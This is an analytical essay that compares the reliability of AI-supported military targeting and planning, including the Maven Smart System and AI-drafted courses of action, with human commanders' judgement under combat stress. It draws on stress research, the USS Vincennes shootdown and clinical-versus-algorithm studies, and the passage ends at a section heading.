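# Are AI-supported military decisions more or less reliable than human commanders' decisions under combat stress?

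## What exactly is being compared?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out possible targets in satellite and drone imagery, summarise intelligence reports and draft plans. Such software is usually called an AI decision-support system. It detects, ranks, summarises or recommends, while a person formally decides. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) similarly describes decision-support systems as computerised tools whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform human decision-making. By contrast, once someone switches on an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without a further human decision.

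Combat stress, the strain of danger, time pressure, sleep loss, overload and physical hardship on people in or near fighting, often leaves decision-makers in a poor state to decide. One argument for military AI is that software feels none of this strain. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, note that AI handles more information faster than a human commander and needs no sleep. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, see a danger in the same speed, because people under time pressure can hardly verify the recommendations and the software has already framed their choice. Both arguments may be sound, but neither establishes how often the resulting decisions are right.

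### From sensor to order

The best-known American system is the Maven Smart System, which the data-integration company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, the platform puts on one map the information that analysts used to collect from separate systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. This includes drone video, radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. In 2024, the version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

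The number of Maven users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official cited by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands the following month, and officials say it processes about 6 million pages of text a day, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

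*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the targeting steps that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps followed while it helped to develop Maven: soldiers find possible targets, identify and locate them, filter out those that are not both lawful and valid, rank the rest, assign them to firing units, and fire. Software can be used at nearly every step, but the work and the mistakes differ from step to step.

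At the start, an image detector, a computer-vision model trained on labelled pictures, marks whatever resembles an object class it has learned. In Maven, the mark is a yellow box on the screen. In the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, a corps targeting officer describes a detector that searches satellite images for missile launchers, towed guns, radars, ships and other objects. Analysts accept or reject each detection. The staff then carries out target vetting, a check before a strike that the intelligence behind a target is accurate and current, and compares the target with priorities and standards the commander has already approved. In a January 2023 exercise, the corps's detector found training equipment at bases in North Carolina and Nevada, after which a B-52 bombed the first site and artillery fired live rounds at the second.

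Systems further along the chain generate courses of action. A course of action is one option for carrying out a military task, specifying which forces do what, where, when and with what weapons. Maven does this in a limited way. A user selects a detected target, and the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that drafts multiple courses of action for a staff to consider.

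Rosen and Anderson-Samways use a hypothetical case to show how much such a generator determines before people decide. An analyst receives a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of harm to civilians, picks one, and asks for strike options. New intelligence then indicates that the target is about to move. The analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already in the area, and the revised plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer must now weigh the risk that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians. They still have a real and difficult choice to make, but the software supplied the ranked list, the confidence levels and the options.

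The third example is a language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots. It is trained on text and can answer questions, draft documents and condense a day's reporting into a page. Maven's language functions ran on Claude, from the AI company Anthropic, until Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in 2026; OpenAI has since replaced Anthropic, according to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026). During the 2026 war with Iran, staff at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built a tool inside Maven that gave their commander a summary of the previous 24 hours in about 15 seconds. An official said the same job had taken people four to five hours of work. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, which relays the official's interview with the trade outlet DefenseScoop, says DefenseScoop reported no independent verification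 of the time saved. Even a verified time saving would not show that the summary was complete.

Errors in a summary are also harder to catch. If a detector draws a box around the wrong vehicle, an analyst can check the picture, but if a summary omits an important report, the reader can find the omission only by opening the originals. For this reason, Probasco, Toner and colleagues argue in *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025) that a summariser suitable for a trained intelligence officer may be unsuitable for a senior commander, who lacks the background to notice missed indicators or invented facts.

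After a person approves a strike, Maven automatically sends the target data and fire orders to the artillery.

### Person, machine, and person with machine

People who disagree about whether AI or officers decide better are often comparing different pairs from among four cases. The rested officer, whom most peacetime tests measure, has slept, has time and sits in a quiet room. The stressed officer may be the same person after three bad nights, with only minutes to decide. The machine alone is scored against an answer key, with nobody checking its output. The stressed officer with a machine receives its output, has limited time to examine it, and decides.

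When a military decision is AI-supported, a person still formally makes it, and in war that person works under combat stress. So Probasco and colleagues advise commanders to assess the human-machine team as a single system. The relevant comparison is therefore between people under combat stress who have AI support and those who don't. Trials in which software outscores rested officers and studies in which exhausted soldiers perform badly provide only indirect evidence for this comparison.

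The team's performance also can't be predicted from the separate scores of the officer and the machine. If the officer accepts every output, the team is exactly as good as the machine, and if the officer ignores every output, it is exactly as good as the officer alone. The team beats both only when the officer can tell, often enough, which outputs to trust. People make two kinds of mistake in doing this. Automation bias is following a machine's advice, or failing to act because it gave no warning, when the evidence at hand shows that this is wrong. Algorithm aversion is rejecting machine advice that is right, or more reliable than one's own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the cruiser USS Vincennes as an example of such rejection. By its account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner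 in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted its own wrong judgement and shot the aircraft down.

The human side of the comparison is also complicated, because a commander without AI still has a staff, maps, radios and older software. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, with Maven and roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. If an army uses AI to reduce its staffs, the comparison is between a few people with the software and many people without it, and the larger group has far more people who could catch an error.

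### What "reliable" means

Reliability means how often decisions are right, how consistent they are when the same case recurs, and how well they hold up when conditions change. A person or a machine may be strong in one of these and weak in another.

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right, and consistency is whether the same case gets the same decision. An officer who sees no target in an image at noon but identifies one in the same image at four in the morning is inconsistent. A conventional image detector gives the same output for the same image, whereas a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so its answers to the same question can differ. A detector can be consistent but inaccurate, for example if it identifies every water tanker as a missile launcher.

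Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a well-calibrated system attaches 80% confidence to each of 100 detections, about 80 of them should be real. Commanders need good calibration because they use confidence to decide what to check first. Probasco and colleagues warn that language models tend to assert false information confidently, which is a misleading form of poor calibration. People can also be poorly calibrated.

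The last part is robustness to change. Engineers call it distribution shift when the data a system receives in use differ from the data it was trained on. They call a system brittle when a change that a competent person would handle sharply reduces its performance. Probasco and colleagues note that a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. A change in weather alone can reduce performance, as soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps found with one of Maven's algorithms.

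### False alarms, misses and the base rate

A single accuracy percentage combines two kinds of error: false alarms, where something is wrongly identified as a target, and misses, where a real target goes undetected. These errors can harm different people. A false alarm that gets through vetting may kill the driver of a fuel truck, while a miss may leave a launcher free to fire on a barracks or a town. Which is worse depends on the situation. A ship's crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile may reasonably tolerate more false alarms than a staff with two days to plan a raid. Most detectors give each object a score and flag those above a threshold that someone sets, so lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

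The number of false alarms to expect also depends on the base rate, the share of examined objects that really are targets. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers. It detects 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the other vehicles.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Other vehicles | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

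Only 18 of the 67 flags are right, or about 27%, even though the detector classifies 949 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, an accuracy of almost 95%. Launchers are so rare that a small error rate among the other 980 vehicles produces more false flags than a high success rate among the 20 launchers produces correct ones. (A useless detector that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate.) With 200 launchers among the 1,000 vehicles, the same detector would produce 180 correct flags and 40 false ones, so about 82% of its flags would be right.

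The person who checks the flags can greatly change the share that are correct. Suppose an analyst keeps nine in ten of the real launchers and wrongly keeps one in ten of the other flagged vehicles. About 16 launchers and 5 other vehicles remain, so roughly three in four of the remaining flags are correct, but two more launchers are missed. If the analyst is exhausted and approves every flag, the share stays at 27%. The check also depends on how much time the analyst has. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope units with Maven will make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If a cell of 20 people divided these evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

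Judged by harm alone, striking all 67 flagged vehicles would make sense only if failing to strike a launcher were at least 2.7 times as bad as hitting the wrong vehicle (49 divided by 18). International humanitarian law also obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, so meeting that threshold would not by itself permit firing on unchecked vehicles.

### Why the right answer is scarce in war

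All these measures require ground truth, meaning knowledge of what the vehicle really was or what the enemy really intended. The illustration gives us this knowledge, but in war people often never learn it. A strike may destroy the evidence, and the enemy has good reason to hide or falsify what is left. The truth is even harder to learn for vehicles that analysts dismissed, because nobody goes to inspect them, and a missed launcher may be discovered only if it fires. Even the feedback used to improve Maven's detector consists of analysts' judgements about what to accept or reject, so an analyst's error can pass into the next model as if it were fact.

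The difficulty is greater for plans, because a commander carries out one course of action and no one can rerun the battle with another. Probasco and colleagues compare the problem with weather forecasting. Forecasters have enormous quantities of data, well-understood physical laws and a steady supply of outcomes to check, yet their forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. Combat data are scarce, and much of what matters in them is human behaviour that observers see only indirectly. Simulation is of limited help because few tactical or operational models of war, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated.

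Even with perfect data, some uncertainty would remain. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss. So the outcome of a single decision does not prove whether the decision was good. A commander who takes a road with a 10% chance of ambush over one with a 40% chance has chosen well even if an ambush occurs, and a reckless guess can succeed. Judging a decision requires either knowing what the commander could have known at the time or counting the results of many similar decisions, and wars seldom provide many similar decisions with known answers.

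Armed forces can easily count output, such as the number of strikes. Harper reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war, but that figure does not include an error rate. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of judgement quality, but supports this with figures on speed and staffing, which cannot show whether judgement suffered. Exercises make errors easier to measure, because the army knows where it parked the equipment that the detector has to find. However, they remove the mortal danger and the enemy who is really trying to deceive.

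## How does combat stress change human judgement?

Researchers can't put officers in mortal danger to measure how well they decide, but they can reproduce much else about war, including sleepless nights, long marches, short rations and time pressure. Many of the studies take place during courses for elite-unit candidates, where armed forces already impose these conditions. Tired people mainly overlook things, while frightened people tend to see threats that aren't there. Time pressure seems to impair experienced people's judgement less than beginners', although experienced people can also fix on a wrong first impression.

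### Sleep loss

The best-known measurements come from a 2002 study by Harris Lieberman and colleagues at the US Army's institute for environmental medicine. They tested 68 trainees for the Navy SEALs, the US Navy's special forces, during Hell Week, when candidates exercise almost continuously and hardly sleep. After about 72 hours, the trainees took short tests, including one of vigilance, which required them to watch a screen for faint, rare signals. Their vigilance had fallen by 37%, according to *Military tactical adaptive decision making during simulated military operational stress* (2023), and their working memory and mood had also deteriorated.

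Three years later, Lieberman's group reported on 31 officers from an elite Army unit who spent 53 hours in simulated combat in the heat. The officers slept about three hours in all and lost about 4 kg, most of it water. According to the 2023 paper, their reaction time worsened by 20% and their performance on a memory task by 40%. Lieberman's group judged the overall decline to be worse than alcohol intoxication typically causes.

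Shooting holds up better than vigilance, though not always. In a laboratory simulation, 13 volunteers marched, drilled and navigated with little sleep or food. Their vigilance, reaction time and short-term memory declined, but their marksmanship stayed stable. The SEAL trainees, however, shot less accurately during Hell Week, according to *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy*, a 2026 meta-analysis. *Energy Deficiency in Soldiers*, a review of the effects of short rations, reports worse shooting after a 21-day field exercise but no change after four days of training with a severe food shortage. Shooting likely holds up better because an aimed shot takes a few seconds of concentration, which a tired person can often still manage, while watching a screen takes hours of it.

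Tactical decision-making may also decline less than vigilance. In the 2023 paper's own experiment, 48 servicemen took a test of tactical decision-making before and during 48 hours on half their usual sleep and food. The average score fell by less than 2%, and the men who maintained their scores were on average fitter and more resilient. But these conditions were much milder than Hell Week, so the result doesn't show that a commander can decide well after three days awake.

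Sleep loss matters most in jobs that consist of watching. An analyst who searches drone video for rare launchers will miss more of them as vigilance falls, and will also become less consistent, because lapses in attention are intermittent.

Caffeine reverses part of the loss. The SEAL trainees took 100, 200 or 300 mg of caffeine, or a placebo, and *International society of sports nutrition position stand* reports that vigilance and reaction time improved at the two higher doses. In *Caffeine improves reaction time, vigilance and logical reasoning during extended periods*, Kamimori, McLellan and colleagues (2014) studied 20 special forces soldiers over three nights awake, each followed by four hours of afternoon sleep. Repeated 200 mg doses improved the soldiers' reaction time, vigilance and logical reasoning.

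Rest also helps. Lieberman's group tested 15 soldiers within two hours of their last exercise at Ranger School, the US Army's gruelling leadership course, then after 48 hours of rest and again after 108 days. *A systematic review of resilient performance in defence and security settings* (2022) reports that their performance improved over time, although only eight of the 15 took the last test and some of the gain may have come from practice. A headquarters can therefore start trying to steady its decisions by providing coffee and scheduling time for sleep.

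### Hunger, heat and cold

*Understanding stressors in combination* (2026) cites a study of survival training in which total sleep deprivation impaired thinking more than going entirely without food. The paper also notes that hunger impairs two of the more demanding mental abilities, switching between tasks and holding back a response. A soldier about to fire needs the second ability to stop when the supposed fighter turns out to be a farmer. Hunger probably matters little for desk work in the short run, because in the laboratory studies that *Energy Deficiency in Soldiers* reviews, two days of short rations alone reduced mental performance during exercise but not at rest.

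Heat has a less consistent effect. In experiments for *Physiological challenges in harsh environments*, a thesis on military and other strenuous work, people exercised in the heat until they were dehydrated and at or near their maximum heart rate. Their mood deteriorated badly, but their thinking held up. Heat impairs performance most on monotonous, repetitive tasks. Cold can also impair performance. The Ranger School graduates did worse on vigilance and pattern recognition when the researchers chilled them.

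Field exercises are realistic because they combine these hardships, but researchers then can't tell how much each one contributed to any decline. Lieberman's officers, for example, were hot, thirsty, hungry and exhausted all at once. Vrijkotte, Roelands and colleagues (2016), in *Sustained military operations and cognitive performance*, add that the size of the loss is hard to establish because stress affects different mental abilities differently and the tests of those abilities are complicated. The percentages above are therefore specific to particular courses and tests and don't give a general rate at which judgement declines in war.

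### Fear

Some of the strongest evidence on fear comes from military survival schools, where instructors hold trainees in a mock prison camp and interrogate them. In 2004, Charles Morgan and colleagues reported on 509 service members who had gone through this training. Each interrogation lasted about 40 minutes, so the trainees had plenty of time to look at their interrogators. A day after their release, the trainees tried to pick them out. Among those who viewed a live line-up, only 30% correctly identified an interrogator who had physically confronted them, compared with 62% for one who had only questioned them.

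The experiment's result contradicts the common belief that terror makes a face easier to remember. A vivid report to a commander from someone who has just been under attack may therefore still be wrong. However, the experiment tested memory for faces and subjected participants to hunger and sleep loss, so it provides little direct evidence about tactical choices.

In a 2012 experiment on decisions to shoot, Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues showed 36 police officers videos of suspects who suddenly appeared and either fired a gun or surrendered. For half of the test, a small cannon could fire plastic pellets back at the officers. With the cannon on, the officers shot more often at suspects who were surrendering. They also reacted faster to armed suspects, and their aim got worse. Their eye movements hardly changed, so the researchers concluded that the officers were looking in the right places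 but acting on what they expected to see.

Fear lowered the officers' threshold for firing, which makes false alarms more likely and misses less likely. The tired analyst's error is different and needs a different remedy. A second look may help an analyst who has missed something, but a frightened person may look again and see the same threat. The officers faced only a painful pellet, and they decided alone. It is uncertain whether the same shift occurs in a command post many kilometres from the enemy, though people there can fear for their troops.

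### Haste and experience

Hurried people use less of the information in front of them. When the marketing researcher Peter Wright asked students in 1974 to judge cars, those under time pressure considered fewer features and gave more weight to unfavourable ones. Ignoring minor details saves time and often does no harm. In air defence, though, giving extra weight to signs of danger can lead a commander to treat an unclear contact as an attacker.

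Experience offers some protection. In 1988, Roberta Calderwood, Gary Klein and Beth Crandall found that chess masters' moves deteriorated much less in speed games than those of weaker players. Klein, an American psychologist, had earlier interviewed 26 fire commanders about 156 decisions they had made at fires. The commanders had 23 years of experience on average, and in about four out of five decisions they had recognised the type of fire and acted on that, instead of comparing options as Klein had expected them to.

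In what Klein called recognition-primed decision-making, a commander sees a situation as typical and so has a sense of which cues matter, what should happen next, which goals are realistic and what usually works. The commander imagines carrying out the first plausible action, then does it if it seems likely to work, and otherwise adjusts it or considers another. If events contradict the commander's expectations, he or she should reassess the situation. The process is quick because the commander doesn't need to list alternatives, which helps explain why a veteran may decide well in a minute when a novice with a checklist cannot.

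However, the model describes how experts decide, and interviews about past fires cannot show how often their decisions were right. People remember their reasoning imperfectly and tend to retell it as a coherent story. Recognition also depends on the commander having seen similar cases and learned how they ended, which war seldom allows. It fails if the first impression is wrong and the commander doesn't notice.

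In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of Rangers, elite American infantry, in Afghanistan in August 2009. They were 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Intercepted radio traffic indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. One Ranger was shot, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

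Exhaustion may have contributed, but a rested officer would have received the same three reports and might well have given the same order. Agreement among sources is strong evidence only if they are independent, and men who have all been waiting hours for an attack may interpret the same ambiguous movement in the same way.

### What happened aboard the USS Vincennes

Memory is often the only record of a mistake made under combat stress, but investigators of the USS Vincennes also had recordings from the ship's computers. The cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. Its Aegis combat system, which links the ship's radar, computers and missiles, had recorded on tape the radar measurements and the buttons that many of the operators pressed. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the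 Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares these tapes with the crew's testimony.

The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other. The turn threw books and loose equipment around the combat information centre, where the crew directed the fight. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas. The airliner left 27 minutes late, so it didn't match the flight schedule that an operator checked.

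An operator labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for anything coming from Iran. Another operator queried it electronically, received a military-mode reply with a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced an F-14. But he had left his equipment aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. One officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, and no one else disputed the F-14 label.

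From then on, the tapes and the crew's accounts diverge.

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported or recalled by crew members |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, above 12,000 feet when the captain fired | Descending, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots and rising |
| Transponder | Only a mode that civil and military aircraft both use | A military mode linked to F-14s |
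| Position | Inside the civil air corridor, 3 to 4 miles from its centre | Moving into an attack position |

A petty officer, increasingly agitated, called out over the internal circuit that the aircraft was descending. The captain's air-defence adviser passed this on without checking the read-out in front of him, which would have shown it climbing. He later testified, "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning people he considered reliable. The captain was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on the adviser. He decided to fire about 3 minutes 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat. He had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles but chose to wait, so he did not simply panic. The crew also sent repeated radio warnings, which the airliner never answered.

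The investigators called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist who had studied combat stress. They suggested that the petty officer became convinced he was watching an F-14 and unconsciously fitted the evidence to that belief, a pattern they called "scenario fulfillment". This resembles recognition in Klein's sense, except that the petty officer did not reconsider when the evidence contradicted his belief. But the experts arrived after the hearings had closed, and the Department of Defense inquiry says only that stress "may have played" a major role. The investigators also considered simpler errors, such as the petty officer reading out the range and listeners mistaking it for the altitude.

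A later explanation involves the Aegis computer system, which first gave the airliner track number 4474 and then changed it to 4131, the number another American ship was using. According to Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, the captain asked about 4474 and received an accurate answer about the wrong aircraft, an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. The official timeline partly fits this. It shows that a British warship reused 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and that a Vincennes operator briefly selected that aircraft, which was flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed the crew reported for the airliner. However, the timeline doesn't include the captain's question, and the inquiry concluded that no mix-up of tracks occurred. If the explanation is right, part of the error came from a confusing computer system rather than from stress.

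Even the importance of the false altitude is disputed. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it decided the outcome, because a climbing aircraft could still attack and this one kept approaching without responding. Both men were above the ship in the chain of command, and the inquiry cleared the crew of blame, so their views deserve some caution.

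### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

The official record contradicts the common account, repeated by Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, that the crew overruled a correct identification by Aegis. In his review of the inquiry, Crowe wrote that the makers of Aegis had never advertised it as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that this was still left to human judgement. The aircraft was labelled "unknown, assumed enemy" in the system until the crew changed the label to F-14.

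Aegis had accurate data that were consistent with an airliner. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on those data alone. But the data could not prove that the aircraft was harmless, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civil air routes and the same transponder mode. The crew therefore did not reject a machine recommendation. The case is an example of people misreporting correct measurements under pressure, not of algorithm aversion.

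The display made this easier. The large screens that the captain and his advisers watched could not show altitude, which appeared only as a number on smaller read-outs. Crowe recommended adding a sign for "ascending" or "descending".

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, provides a rough comparison. Its captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged the same aircraft to be no threat, while some of his crew were shouting that it was an airliner. But he was not in the gunfight and the aircraft wasn't heading for his ship, so stress alone can't explain the difference in judgement.

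### Training for stress

Fogarty recommended that the Navy study stress among crews of ships with such complex systems. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci also announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. In 1990, the Navy started Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme in which psychologists and naval officers studied together how teams make decisions and how to train them.

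One method from this work was stress exposure training. Trainees first learn what stress will do to them, then practise the skills they need, and finally use those skills while instructors gradually add noise, time pressure and extra tasks. Even the first step can help. In a 1996 experiment, Caroline Inzana and colleagues gave 92 Navy enlisted personnel a decision task, in some cases under stress. Those told what to expect felt less anxious and made fewer errors under stress than those given only general instructions. That year, Teri Saunders and colleagues combined 37 studies of similar training, with 1,837 participants, and found a large reduction in performance anxiety and a smaller but clear improvement in performance.

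The programme also trained whole teams. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty taught naval teams to recognise when a colleague was overloaded and to pass on what that person needed before being asked. In simulated missions, these teams performed better than untrained teams. The training addresses part of what went wrong on the Vincennes, where the internal circuit was crowded and nobody checked the alarming reports. However, the simulations had known answers, and no one can say how many wartime mistakes the training has prevented.

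A fair comparison should measure AI against officers who have trained for combat stress. Comparing it with untrained officers would credit the software with gains that better training might also have produced.

### From tired soldiers to busy headquarters

Most of this evidence concerns people unlike the commander of a large force. *Ad libitum caffeine consumption, cognitive performance, and sleep in special forces soldiers* (2024), for example, followed 28 Israeli soldiers through the 96-hour exercise that ends roughly 16 months of training. Lieberman's 31 officers were more senior, but both groups took short tests of reaction, memory and reasoning. Neither group had to weigh a lawyer's objection, decide which of two intelligence reports to believe, or choose between courses of action whose results would appear days later. *Transcutaneous and transcranial electrical stimulation for enhancing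 military performance* notes that the mental demands of military work vary widely with specialty and rank.

The stress in a headquarters is also different. Staff usually have food and shelter, but they deal with too many messages, too little time and broken sleep, often for weeks, whereas the harshest studies last three or four days. Long experience may protect a general from some of this, and a staff can catch errors, but it can also spread them. More than a dozen people were working in the Vincennes's combat information centre, and once several of them had heard an aircraft called an F-14, each repetition seemed to confirm it.

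The evidence on how people perform under stress is therefore clearest for the lower steps of the targeting process. The SEAL trainees did almost exactly what an imagery analyst does, watching a screen for a rare signal, and their results give good reason to expect an exhausted analyst to miss targets. The nearest result for planning a battle is that servicemen on half their normal sleep did less than 2% worse on a test far simpler than a commander's job. No comparable experiment has put experienced commanders and their full staffs through days of realistic overload and scored their plans against known right answers.

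## When do algorithms judge better than experts?

The longest series of comparisons between experts' judgments and formal rules comes from psychology and medicine, where researchers can often check later which was right. In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical models. They forecast such things as how well students would do and whether someone would become violent. The models were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had (Kahneman and Klein, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, 2009).

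Experts and algorithms may start from the same facts but combine them differently. In the clinical method, a person thinks the facts over and sometimes discusses them with colleagues, while in the mechanical method an equation or other fixed procedure produces the answer (Grove and Meehl, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*).

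*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of 136 such studies of human health and behaviour. The mechanical method was about 10% more accurate on average. By Kahneman and Klein's breakdown, it was more accurate in 63 studies and the experts were more accurate in 8. The other 65 showed no difference, but the mechanical method has the advantage of being cheaper.

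This record needs care when applied to war. Researchers can compare algorithms with experts only on tasks that have many similar cases and a known answer for each, and building a good formula requires the same conditions. The record therefore excludes tasks that lack them, including most of what a general does.

### Why simple rules win

People often give different answers when they see the same case twice. A formula gives the same weight to the same evidence every time, and this consistency explains much of its advantage.

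In an experiment published in 1970, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Others had diagnosed the patients independently. Goldberg calculated how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales, then applied those weights mechanically to new cases. The resulting formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, even though it was based only on that clinician's own judgments.

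To see why, suppose a formula that applies a clinician's own weights identically every time gives scores that correlate 0.5 with the truth, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The clinician's actual answers correlate only 0.8 with those scores, because mood, fatigue and distraction push them up or down at random. The answers then correlate 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 with the truth. If several nights of broken sleep reduced the 0.8 to 0.6, the answers' correlation with the truth would fall to 0.3, while the formula's would stay at 0.5.

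This is probably the best general reason to expect software to help people under combat stress, since sleep loss causes intermittent lapses in attention. But the calculation assumes that the clinician's departures from the formula are pure noise, and some departures are correct. For example, an analyst who notices that a "launcher" is made of plywood is right to reject it, even if the formula would not.

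Meehl also blamed clinicians for neglecting base rates when they discussed individual patients. An imagery analyst can make the same mistake by focusing on how closely a vehicle resembles a launcher and forgetting how rare launchers are. Banks face a similar problem because few loans default. Kahneman and Klein report that algorithms have largely replaced loan officers and made lending decisions faster and fairer.

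### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his experiments on faulty intuition, read Meehl's book in 1955 while serving in the Israeli army. His duties included assessing candidates for officer training through field tests and interviews. He felt he knew each candidate and could tell how the man would perform, eventually even in combat. Figures from the officer school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he was just as confident in the next one.

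Gary Klein had come to admire experts through his work with fire commanders. When the two men set out to compare their views, they expected to disagree, but they converged on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

- The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what is happening or about to happen.
- The expert must have had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with prompt and clear feedback.

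Experienced nurses who care for newborns meet both conditions. Some could detect a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Experts who forecast distant political events don't meet the first condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed such experts for years and found that they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

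An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is right, because a mistaken intuition feels the same as a skilled one. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein mention an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, didn't wash his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Similarly, if a military unit recorded every man killed in a strike as a fighter unless someone proved otherwise, its officers would see their target choices confirmed even when they were wrong.

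Kahneman and Klein cite warfare and poker as environments that are both regular and very uncertain. A commander can acquire skill because good moves improve the odds, even though they don't guarantee success. Kahneman and Klein add that most professionals are skilled at only some of their tasks. The two conditions are therefore more useful when applied to one task at a time than to war as a whole.

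### Four military tasks

| Task | Are the cues regular? | Is feedback prompt and clear? | Who probably does better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a vehicle type | Yes, unless the enemy disguises it | In training, but seldom in war | The algorithm, on scenes like those it learned from |
| Timing an air defence shot | Yes, mostly physics | Yes, in tests and simulators | The algorithm |
| Estimating supplies | Mostly | Yes, often within days | The algorithm, until the campaign changes |
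| Reading an enemy commander's intention | Weak and often faked | Rare, late and ambiguous | Neither is dependable |

A tank's shape and size are steady cues, and an instructor can tell a trainee at once whether an answer was right. In a 1992 review of professions, James Shanteau listed photo interpreters among those who develop real expertise. Detectors do well for the same reasons. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of published work that reports no new tests, Ogîgău-Neamțiu (2026) puts Maven's accuracy in identifying objects above 90% in good conditions and notes that it falls when conditions differ from the training data. In tasks this regular, people fail mainly through lapses of attention, so a detector's advantage should be greatest over a sleep-deprived analyst.

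In air defence, a computer with accurate measurements of an aircraft's speed, height and distance can calculate in milliseconds when to fire a missile so that it hits. Deciding whether the aircraft is hostile is much harder. Even accurate measurements may not distinguish an airliner from an attacker, as on the Vincennes, and few crews ever face a real case from which they could learn to tell the two apart.

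Supply is the part of an army's work most like business, because a staff that forecasts next week's fuel use learns the true figure a week later and can correct its method. Ogîgău-Neamțiu says that models trained on records from Iraq, Afghanistan and Ukraine can predict consumption of ammunition, fuel and spare parts. He classes this as a decision under risk, where past data give usable odds, rather than under certainty. The distinction matters because a forecast based on a counter-insurgency campaign could badly underestimate how many shells are fired in an artillery war.

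Experts and algorithms have equally little evidence for judging what an enemy commander intends. Shanteau listed intelligence analysts among the professions in which experience brings little skill. The enemy hides valid cues and plants false ones, and an analyst who warned of an attack that never came may not learn whether the enemy called it off or never planned it.

### Poor cues hurt the algorithm as well

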